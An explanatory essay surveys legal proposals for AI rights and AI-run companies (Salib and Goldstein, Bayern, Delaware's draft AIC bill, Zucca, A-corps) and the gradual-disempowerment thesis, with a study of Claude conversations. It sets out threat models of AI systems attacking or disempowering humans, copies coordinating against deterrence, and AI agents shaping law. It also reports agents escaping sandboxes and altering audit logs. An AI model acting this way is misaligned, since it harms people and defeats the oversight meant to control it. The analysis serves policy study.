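Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is stronger evidence because it offered that chance at random, whereas Indian cities where people already got along may have traded more. Still, Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite trading heavily. All these traders were also humans with roughly equal abilities and the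 same basic needs, so the evidence may not apply to trade with AI systems.

### How much trust the peace requires

The figure of 1,667 exchanges doesn't allow for a gain far in the future usually being worth less than one today. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just mean more exchanges, but sometimes no number of exchanges would be enough. Suppose each exchange has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, perhaps because a new government might repeal the AIs' rights. The expected total from trade is then 3 divided by 0.001, or 3,000, however long the game could run, while a surprise attack would yield 5,000. With these payoffs, trade is worth more than an attack only if the chance of a breakdown stays below 0.06 per cent per exchange.

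The numbers are illustrative, and a real bargain might be worth far more than three units. But future trade would discourage war only if it were both large and fairly secure compared with the possible gains from war.

The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, as though the attacker had forfeited everything it earned by trading. If an attacker could keep those earnings, then before any exchange that both sides knew to be the last, a side could gain 5,000 more by attacking or 3 more by trading. Each side would expect the other to attack then and would try to strike earlier. Salib and Goldstein concede that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end.

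Even when the game has no fixed end, peace is only one of two stable outcomes. The other is mutual attack, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. How sure one side must be that the other will keep the peace depends on the payoffs, especially on how much trade lies ahead.

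| Exchanges expected | Total from trade | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 12.5% |

When trade first becomes more valuable than war, almost any suspicion makes attack the better choice. Trust becomes easier as the gains from trade grow, and Salib and Goldstein expect them to become enormous. They also want humans to grant rights early, before AI systems could win or even start a war. Humans would then be giving up value they could have taken, which would show that they meant to cooperate.

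Giving AI systems rights early might be a mistake that humans could not undo. Salib and Goldstein doubt this, because people would probably unite to override the rights after a frightening attack. But an AI system could draw the same conclusion, and rights that humans can easily override are weak evidence of good faith. Rights could be both reversible and credible only if humans would revoke them after an attack but never merely for profit, which an ordinary legislature would find hard to guarantee.

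### What humans would still have to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems could have reason to trade with people even if the systems can do everything better. Their argument rests on the economic idea of comparative advantage, which means being able to do a job while giving up less than someone else would.

They imagine a tax lawyer who charges clients $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 in fees. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant, even though she could do the work herself in half the time.

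An AI might be in the lawyer's position. Suppose its goal is to find prime numbers and it never has enough computer chips. Using chips to steer robots around its server room leaves fewer for finding primes. People don't need advanced chips to live, so the AI could hire them to maintain the servers and pay them with something it can easily produce, such as a vaccine formula. The better it became at finding primes, the more its chips would be worth, and the more it could afford to pay.

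Salib and Goldstein think that people could become immensely wealthy this way. AI systems would be too expensive for many ordinary jobs, so people would go on hiring one another and would have better technology to work with. Work that still needed people might even make up a growing share of the economy as other goods became cheap. This is called a Baumol effect, and it explains why farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy when they became more efficient. AIs would also have reason to invest in human skills, much as American firms build factories and train workers abroad.

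All this depends on what the AIs are short of. If they lacked electricity rather than chips, they would be competing with people for something humans need to survive. An AI would then have reason to take the world's power supply and, in the article's words, "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein concede that private-law rights would not prevent this. Trade in land or minerals could postpone a conflict, but only until the AIs had bought what they wanted.

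Comparative advantage also doesn't fully support the argument. It shows that two parties can both gain from trade compared with not trading, but not that the weaker party's wage will buy enough food, or that paying her is more profitable than robbing her. The lawyer hires the accountant because her price is low, but the law keeps the lawyer from taking her house. Whether anyone could enforce such a law between humans and powerful AIs is the point in dispute.

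### If one side becomes far stronger

Salib and Goldstein use a simple example to show that both sides can do better by settling, because war destroys resources. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect an average of 40 per cent of the original resources from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that.

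If the AIs would win nine times out of ten, war is worth 72 per cent of everything to them and 8 per cent to humans. A peaceful deal is still possible, but humans might have to accept little more than 8 per cent. That world would be at peace, but it could also be under machine rule. The case for rights is about avoiding war, so it is much less reassuring to someone who worries about gradual disempowerment.

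If an AI could win without losing anything and needed nothing from people, it would have no reason to make a deal with them. Salib and Goldstein accept this but think only an extraordinarily powerful system would be in that position. Its weapons would have to kill people without damaging anything useful, and work too fast for people to destroy resources out of spite.

They also describe a scenario in which rights make matters worse. Humans grant rights to a system of moderate power, which uses its earnings to grow stronger. Eventually it has little to fear from war and nothing to gain from trade, so it attacks humans, who might have won an earlier war but now have no chance.

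To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. Regulators could demand records of how the systems used their computing power. Courts would base fines on how much a violation helped a system escape control, since a violation might do no harm at first. Humans could also invest in defence. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would still make war more damaging for the AIs, as would an emergency plan to cripple the production of advanced chips.

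They conclude that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. In their model, war with a moderately powerful system is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. This conclusion depends on the prisoner's dilemma describing the situation accurately. If humans could have kept control without any deal, the earnings of a system with rights would create a new danger.

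Salib and Goldstein reply that giving rights to a truly weak system would do little harm, because humans could still control it. But they classify any system that would become dangerous with a little more money as moderately powerful already. This makes their reply partly true by definition, and it wouldn't help an official decide whether to give a particular system rights. They themselves think it will be hard to know when moderately powerful systems are about to arrive.

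They also say that a ban on building such systems might be wise if it were feasible. So their disagreement with Hoel and Aguirre, who want to refuse AI systems even modest rights, is partly about whether humans can still choose to keep AI under control.

### The rights they would withhold

Salib and Goldstein would withhold some human rights from AI systems. A right to self-improvement could suddenly upset the balance of power. A right to privacy would let a system hide what it could do, and wars often begin when two sides misjudge each other's strength. They also oppose a right to reproduce, because software is easy to copy.

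They make no firm prediction about political rights. If politics is mainly a contest over public money, giving AIs the vote would benefit them only at humans' expense. But without votes, AIs might fear that a government would tax away everything they earned. Foreign companies and immigrants, however, often trade securely without a vote, because a government that taxed them to ruin would lose the benefits of their business.

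Copying causes a further problem for the model, which treats all AI systems as one player. Salib and Goldstein defend this by arguing that millions of copies with the same goals are in effect a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. But such a group would be hard to deter, because if a court fined or suspended one copy, the others could keep pursuing the same goal. And if all the copies refused to work at once, humans would have no other supplier. Salib and Goldstein accept that easy coordination among many copies could destroy the incentive to keep the peace. Their proposal probably works best with many systems that have different goals, since each would then want the law to protect it from the others as well as from humans.

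### Personhood as a precaution

Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher, also proposes limited legal personhood in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), but mainly to deal with accountability. He worries about cases in which an AI system does something serious and nobody can say which person is responsible. One of his examples is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs set off a market collapse that no one intended.

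Brensing appeals to the precautionary principle, which justifies preventive measures against serious or irreversible harm even when the science is uncertain. Nobody can yet tell whether an AI system is conscious, and he thinks societies should build institutions that don't depend on the answer. In his proposal, an AI system would run an operating company with a defined purpose, inside a holding company that humans control and that bears ultimate liability. The operating company could own assets, make contracts and appear in court. If the arrangement went wrong, humans could withdraw the system's legal powers. He reports that a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

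Brensing's proposal is much easier to reverse than Salib and Goldstein's, so it would do less to prevent the war they fear. If the holding company can take back everything, an AI has little more security than if it were simply property. The design could still help injured people find someone to sue. The precautionary principle supports both granting and withholding powers, because granting them to AI systems could itself cause irreversible harm. Brensing tries to address this risk by making the powers revocable.

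### When AI agents help to make the rules

In the games, humans set the legal rules and the AIs respond to them. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this division of roles would last. Noam Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, expects AI agents to comply with the law in some cases and break it in others, and to use contracts and courts to pursue their goals. He also expects them to help write, interpret and enforce the law, including the rules that govern AI agents.

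The case for private-law rights faces a difficulty because peace depends on payoffs set by law, and AI agents that could influence the law could gradually change those payoffs in their own favour. Banning them from buying political influence would not be enough to prevent this, since ordinary lawsuits also make law. A company that is often in court can settle the cases it expects to lose and appeal the ones it expects to win, so that over the years precedent comes to favour it. AI systems with the right to sue could do the same over much longer periods and with far lower legal costs.

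AI agents don't need rights to influence the law. Kolt points out that law firms, courts and governments already use AI extensively, and that AI agents can draft legislation and interpret contracts. Denying them the right to sue would close one route to influence but leave these others open. Kolt doesn't consider the outcome settled, and he hopes humans and AI agents can reshape the law together in a way that preserves human control. He supports designing AI systems to follow the law and respect its values, but warns that this will be harder with superintelligent agents because people wrote existing law without them in mind.

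## Can an AI system already control a company?

Salib and Goldstein propose that legislatures give AI systems private-law rights. Companies already have these rights, so an AI system in control of a company could use them without any new law. An owner can easily give an AI system control in practice by telling her staff to do whatever it recommends, but she can take back that control at any time. The worry about machine rule depends more on whether a company could lawfully run with nobody able to take back control.

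### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that American law may already allow this. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a business entity whose owners, called members, normally do not answer for its debts. A corporation would suit the purpose less well, because Delaware, for example, requires human directors. LLC statutes leave most internal arrangements to a contract called the operating agreement. The plan in Bayern's *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), which he developed in later work, runs roughly as follows:

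1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must act as a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program to the company, with money and anything else it needs.
4. She withdraws, and nobody replaces her.

The agreement makes the company's conduct depend on the program's output, but the program never becomes a legal person or a party to the agreement. A lease can similarly tie the rent to inflation without making the statistics office a party. The company holds the property and the rights. Once the founder has left, no human member remains to change the agreement.

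The founder's withdrawal is the doubtful step. Many states base their LLC statutes on a model act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern read this as a default rule that the founder could remove in the operating agreement before she left, because the act doesn't list it among the provisions that such an agreement may not change. If a court disagreed, she could form two companies and make each the sole member of the other. Both would then have a member, though no human would own either.

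Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), thought Bayern's reading stretched the statutes beyond what legislators intended. The 90-day rule looks like a grace period for finding a new owner after the only member dies. A judge who gave weight to that purpose would be unlikely to read the rule as permission for a company to remain permanently without an owner. An arrangement in which two companies own each other fits the wording better, but a court could treat it as a sham.

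*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) gives Bayern's reading some support. It refers to a 2023 essay in *Science*, which John Nay co-wrote, arguing that the law of several states doesn't clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. This is a weaker claim than saying the law permits it. But a company that paid its bills might operate for years before anyone had a reason to ask a court to decide the question.

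A founder could also remain a member and promise not to interfere. This would be much safer legally but much easier to reverse, since a sole member can ordinarily amend the operating agreement or close the company.

### Why one permissive state matters

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, took Bayern's argument as a warning. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he predicted that companies without human controllers would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A program that runs a smuggling business can't be sent to prison. A company would also give the program an identity, so it could trade and hire people without revealing that no human was in charge.

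According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), LoPucki argued for banning algorithms from running businesses. But he thought a ban would be almost impossible for a single government to enforce, because companies can move to another legal system and governments compete to attract them.

In the United States this competition depends on the internal affairs doctrine, under which courts judge a company's internal organisation by the law of the state where it was formed. Suppose a Delaware company has a warehouse in Ohio. Ohio law governs its wages and the speed of its vans, but Delaware law determines who may manage it and, generally, whether its owner must pay its debts. An Ohio resident hit by one of the vans could therefore sue under Ohio negligence law, but Delaware law could still protect the owner's money.

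So a single state could make AI-run companies available to businesses across the country. Delaware is especially well placed to do this because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). But other states can still license and police what a company does within their borders, and some might refuse to recognise a company with an AI manager, especially if they ban AI personhood. Congress could also override the doctrine for the whole country.

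### What Delaware has drafted

Delaware's plan began with a joint resolution of its legislature, according to the Delaware AI Commission's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025). The commission then formed a subcommittee to design a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which businesses can run tests under relaxed rules. The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and sets the terms for AI-managed businesses called Artificial Intelligence Companies (AICs).

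Every AIC would have exactly one member, which would choose the AI agent. The member could in principle be an individual, but only Delaware entities could apply to join the trial, so each AIC would have a business behind it. An AIC that lost its member would dissolve, so Bayern's plan would not work for an AIC. But the draft does not require a human at the top of the chain of ownership. The applicant would only have to name a human contact.

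The member would keep considerable control. It could change the agent's training and abilities, and could dissolve the company at any time. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut the agent down. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but under the draft only the member may sue to enforce the company's rights. AICs would therefore be poorly suited to shaping the law through repeated lawsuits, a strategy that Kolt's work gives reason to fear.

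The member would have to supply enough capital and keep topping it up. An AIC would need to be able to pay its debts on time and have capital "sufficient" for its business. The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount of cash for it to hold, and its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by at least that amount. The agent would have to keep a signed record of every action it took.

The draft also presumes that an AI agent intends its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. Many legal wrongs depend on intent, so without this rule a company with nobody in it might escape liability for fraud because no human had meant to deceive anyone.

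If the AIC had adequate capital, the member normally wouldn't be liable for its debts or conduct, with two exceptions. The member would be liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, which the draft defines to include conduct the violator should have known was of a prohibited kind. It would also be liable if it let the company do business outside its stated purpose and knew, or should have known, that this was happening.

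A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, or their representatives, would decide which businesses could join. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, and applicants could not appeal. It could exempt a business from particular state rules, unless the agency responsible for a rule objected. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole trial up to 30 months. The Act would expire 36 months after it was enacted unless legislators extended it.

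The draft prohibits only one business, banking. Its definitions also seem to limit AICs to dealing with other organisations, since a "counterparty" cannot be an individual. An AIC could still injure an individual, such as a passer-by.

These terms would make the experiment fairly easy to end. Officials could suspend a participant immediately, and the legislature could still amend or repeal the law for every existing AIC. In Hohfeld's vocabulary, an AIC would have powers but no immunity against losing them.

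### The dispute over the draft

Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, promotes the plan with Nay, who founded the legal AI company Norm Ai. They argue that businesses will use autonomous software whatever legislators do, so the law should give it a recognisable form. With one, an injured party would know whom to sue, and regulators could read the records. If the United States offers no such form, they expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of its courts.

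One weakness of the offshore argument is that joining the trial would be voluntary, and an operator who wants to avoid responsibility has little reason to apply for supervision. The trial could show how careful businesses use AI agents, but it would reveal much less about the operators LoPucki feared.

Delaware also has a financial motive. Fees and taxes from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Fasken reports that Texas and Nevada are now competing for this business. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework for industry, and the state paid it $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). These interests don't show that the proposal is bad, but they are a reason to want independent scrutiny,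 and the draft would exempt many of the trial's records from the state's freedom of information law.

In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the AIC "a solution in search of a problem". Businesses can already use AI agents inside ordinary companies. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the *Financial Times* that the most likely result would be "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, thinks such protection would encourage businesses to use riskier models.

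Another criticism is that the signed records are weak proof of what an agent did if the agent can alter them. The law firm Fasken points to recent incidents in which AI agents altered records and audit logs. Fasken also describes built-in guardrails that would check each action in advance, but the June draft does not require them.

Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, responded to worries about agents escaping from test environments by distinguishing a technical sandbox from a legal one. He compared them to a firewall and a fire code, and said nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The comparison is fair, but a fire code also has to assume that walls sometimes fail. Officials can revoke an AIC's authorisation in minutes, but this would do little good if the agent had already copied itself elsewhere.

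Some support among state legislators has weakened. In a statement on Delaware News, Senator Stephanie Hansen welcomed the original resolution as a way to put Delaware ahead of other states. By September, after the reports of escaped agents, she told WHYY that people did not have "a handle on this right now".

Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Comer feared the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which businesses shape rules to keep out competitors. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* reports that he demanded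 documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November. Meyer questioned the timing, five days before an election, and said he would wait for the political tension to ease.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Committee chairs control document requests, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out, so from January a Democrat will presumably decide whether to press this request. In Delaware, Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill. The legislature returns in January 2027, and because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

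### Who pays when the company can't?

The liability argument predates Delaware's plan. In *Of, for, and by the People*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) opposed legal personhood for AI systems partly because people could use an artificial person to escape the consequences of their choices. Like Chesterman, they worried that the artificial person might have no money to pay its victims. They also doubted that a court could usefully punish it.

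One of their precedents is the International Tin Council, which a group of governments set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing large sums to banks and metal brokers. The English courts held that the debts belonged to the Council, a separate legal person, and that the creditors could not collect from the member governments.

Every company with limited liability protects its owners in this way, and legislatures allow it because investors would otherwise avoid many useful ventures. But if a human employee carelessly injures someone, the victim can usually sue the employee as well as the company. The employee may also fear losing her job, or going to prison if she does something worse. An AIC has no employee to sue or deter, so its capital matters more.

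Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that capital rules applied to each company separately could fail because AI-run companies cost almost nothing to create. The abstract of his paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). The numbers below illustrate his point but do not come from his paper.

Suppose an owner has 100 AI-controlled delivery robots and $2 million of capital. Each robot has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing an accident that costs its victim $1 million. Safety equipment costing $5,000 per robot per year would prevent all these accidents. Equipping every robot would cost $500,000 a year and prevent an average of $1 million in harm a year, so the equipment is worth buying.

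| How the owner arranges the business | Capital in each company | Most that one victim can collect | Owner's average yearly loss without the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 100 robots | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | About $898,000 |
| 20 companies with five robots each | $100,000 | $100,000 | About $98,000 |
| 100 companies with one robot each | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

An owner with one company saves money by buying the safety equipment, but if the same capital is split among 100 companies, leaving the robots unsafe becomes the less expensive choice. Requiring each company to have at least five robots barely helps.

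Delaware's draft doesn't limit how many AICs a business may own. Its annual tax of $1,000 per AIC would add $100,000 to the cost of the last arrangement, which would still be far cheaper than the equipment. During the trial period, though, the committee could refuse the applications. A court might also find that $20,000 is not "sufficient" capital for a robot that can do $1 million of damage, and the member could then have to pay. If a permanent law dropped the committee, victims would depend heavily on how judges interpret "sufficient".

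Zucca adds that many companies may run on the same AI model. Suppose the robots never fail separately, but a flaw in their shared software has a 1 per cent chance each year of making all 100 crash at once. The harm still averages $1 million a year, but each failure now causes $100 million of it. Even the combined company can pay only $2 million of that, so the flaw costs its owner an average of only $20,000 a year. Combining the companies no longer gives the owner enough reason to prevent the harm.

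A stricter capital rule might also miss this danger. Insurance regulators use a standard that requires a firm to be able to survive 99.5 per cent of years. A firm could comply while holding no capital against a shared flaw with a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a disaster, because that is less than the 0.5 per cent the standard allows.

Zucca would combine the liability of all companies under the same control, which would remove the benefit of splitting a business into several companies. He would also make developers liable for harm caused by defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover it. This would put the cost on the business best able to fix the shared flaw. Liability might also make developers reluctant to release useful models, but it can have the same effect on makers of cars and drugs, and the law already holds them responsible for many defects.

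### Using companies to count AI agents

Arbel and colleagues want the law to use AI-run companies for almost the opposite purpose, to make AI agents easier to hold responsible. They imagine a household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult other companies' AI systems, some of which break into a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which agent did it or even how many there were.

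One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI agents would run but identifiable humans would have to own. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and no contract or payment would count as the A-corp's without it. Investigators could use the certificate to trace an action to a company and then to its human owners. Delaware's AIC has a registration number and a named member, but its owner can be another company.

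Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AI agents directly, since owners can't watch every decision. Punishing an agent requires knowing where one agent ends and another begins, which is hard when programs can copy themselves and merge. They expect competition among A-corps to solve this problem. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would hold both. Its AI managers would therefore share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose the wrong agents would waste their resources and fail. Those that survived would behave like single agents with stable goals, and the threat of damages would deter them as it deters ordinary firms.

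This might work for agents that expect to be in business for a long time. An agent that could gain more from one large theft than from years of trade would be harder to deter, as in Salib and Goldstein's game. The plan also requires agents to use A-corps even when they would rather stay anonymous, and Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary adoption would be enough. To stop A-corps from moving to lenient jurisdictions, the risk LoPucki feared, they propose that governments control access to American markets and computing power.

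Arbel and colleagues also address the objection that the plan would speed up gradual disempowerment. Their main safeguard is human ownership. If humans own every A-corp, its property ultimately belongs to them, and courts can reach the resources its agents depend on. Without A-corps, AI agents might gain just as much economic influence without anyone knowing which agents had it or who was behind them.

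But ownership may give humans less control than it seems to. Arbel and colleagues expect a successful A-corp to pursue goals that generally match those of its senior AI managers, and competition would favour A-corps whose managers guard their resources well. The owners would still have legal authority, but their actual control would depend on whether they could replace the managers without ruining the business. A shareholder who understood little of what the company did might be afraid to try.

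## Could machines come to run society without holding any rights?

AI systems could come to run a society without holding any legal rights, just as AI managers could run a company whose shareholder keeps all her legal rights but is afraid to dismiss them. The constitution would say that people govern, and the law would treat every AI system as property, but in practice the systems would decide what firms build, whom the state helps and what most people read. A ban on AI personhood would do little to prevent this, because the systems could gain that power without any change in their legal status.

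AI systems might come to run society gradually, as people hand over one job after another. They might also seize control against their makers' wishes, or a few people might use obedient systems to rule everyone else.

### Why institutions serve people

Most people in a modern economy can buy food, and few expect their own army to take their house. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers two explanations for this. People steer institutions on purpose, for example by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. Institutions also need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and an institution that treats people badly enough runs short of them. This dependence may protect people even more than elections do, but it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

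AI would weaken the dependence by offering a substitute for people. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system wanting power. A manager who replaces a slow department and a ministry that automates its paperwork may both be making sensible choices. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome relative disempowerment if people lose their influence but stay comfortable, and absolute disempowerment if they struggle to meet even basic needs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and might take just a few years.

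### Work and wages

People mostly earn money by making things for one another, and their spending influences what firms make next. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of output for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink, and firms would have less reason to make what wage earners want.

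Competition would push firms to automate. A firm whose staff must approve every order may lose to one whose software orders in seconds. Software is also easy to copy, while an expert takes years to train, and employers pay social security contributions for staff but not for programs. If students think AI will soon do a job, fewer of them will train for it, giving firms even more reason to automate it.

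The economy might look healthy while machines came to run society. In the milder outcome, people live well on dividends or state payments while a growing share of output goes to data centres and other things that AI systems use. In the worse outcome, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy. Salib and Goldstein conceded that their plan for peaceful trade would fail under the same kind of scarcity.

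People found other jobs when earlier machines took over their work, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that those machines did narrow tasks. Somebody using a calculator still has to know what to calculate, whereas AI may be able to do both that and the arithmetic. This history is therefore reassuring only if some valuable work stays beyond AI, or if customers go on preferring a human to do it. The theory is hard to test early because wages could rise at first even if it is right. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow and then collapse before AI can do everything.

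### Taxes, soldiers and officials

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them. Building on this, Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Their account also explains why earlier automation didn't end popular control. Mechanized factories still needed workers, who could stop production by striking.

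AI might change a state's incentives. Suppose a country taxes all income at 30 per cent. At first, workers earn $600 billion a year and firms earn $400 billion. AI-run firms then take over most of the work. The economy doubles, but wages fall to $200 billion.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $600 billion | $200 billion |
| Firms' income | $400 billion | $1,800 billion |
| Tax revenue | $300 billion | $600 billion |
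| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by a tenth | $18 billion | $6 billion |
| Revenue lost in a month-long general strike | $25 billion | $5 billion |

The strike would cost the state about 8 per cent of its yearly revenue before the change but less than 1 per cent afterwards, because the AI-run firms would keep working.

Suppose a school programme costs $10 billion a year and raises wages by a tenth. The treasury gets back $18 billion in the first economy but only $6 billion in the second. A finance minister who cared only about revenue would fund the schools in the first economy and close them in the second.

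But the second state is also twice as rich, so the schools would take 1.7 per cent of its revenue instead of 3.3 per cent. It has lost a financial reason to look after its people, and what it does will depend on its other reasons, above all elections. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly earn no wages but do vote.

States that live on oil offer a partial test. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these "rentier states" suggesting that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, while the government uses its income to keep the elite and the army loyal. *Position* (2026) draws the same parallel and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. Norway, a counterexample, was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one. But oil didn't put most Norwegians out of work, and the state still taxes their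 wages, so the comparison with AI is incomplete.

A government also needs people to enforce its orders. Soldiers and police come from the population they control, and they can refuse to fire on it. Automated forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance could help officials stop a protest before it grew. Courts and government offices depend on human discretion too. Kolt expects AI agents to help with lawmaking. If they did most of it, citizens might need other AI systems to find out what the rules were.

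### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, customs and values as well as art and the media. They treat these as spreading from person to person and competing for attention. A good recipe spreads because it helps the people who use it. Harmful ideas spread too, but one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This has set a rough limit on how destructive an ideology could be.

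The limit would weaken if ideas no longer needed people to spread them. AI systems already write songs and essays, and they could increasingly pass material to one another and choose what people see. Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave a small example in 2023, when it sometimes took on a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

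People may welcome much of this. A chatbot can offer patience and affection at any hour, which few friends can. Human culture could even flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce elaborate traditional work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal within the surrounding states.

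The cultural argument is harder to state precisely than the one about taxes, because culture shapes the wants that institutions are meant to serve. If people grow up with AI companions and come to prefer them, it isn't clear that anyone has taken anything from them. The danger to self-government is more specific, because voters who get their news, arguments and moral advice from a few AI systems could keep every democratic right and still have little independent influence on what the state does.

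### How one loss leads to another

People might try to use one institution to correct another. In the invented country, for instance, the state could tax AI-run firms and pay everyone an income. This would solve the problem of low wages, but it would also leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer depended much on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy would then serve people only as long as the state did.

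Influence in one institution can also do harm by spreading to others. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway lawmakers and public attitudes. Firms that profit from replacing people could do the same, and each success would bring in more money for the next campaign. This resembles Volokh's point about steps that shift political power, except that no legislature has to take the first step.

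### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Most of this is a forecast, but in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem in how people use AI now. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

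Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't truly her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife. It might also draft a public comment for her that misstates her view.

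Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured whether a conversation could have such an effect. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
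| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | About 1 in 300 |

Conversations with severe potential to distort users' value judgements or actions were rarer than those with severe potential to distort their beliefs, but each kind still made up more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Some users sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

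These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The estimates are rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this measure treats a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. Actual harm is probably more common than the conversations show, since a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

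The team also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause, and the users who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with such potential a thumbs-up more often than average, although ratings were lower when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values.

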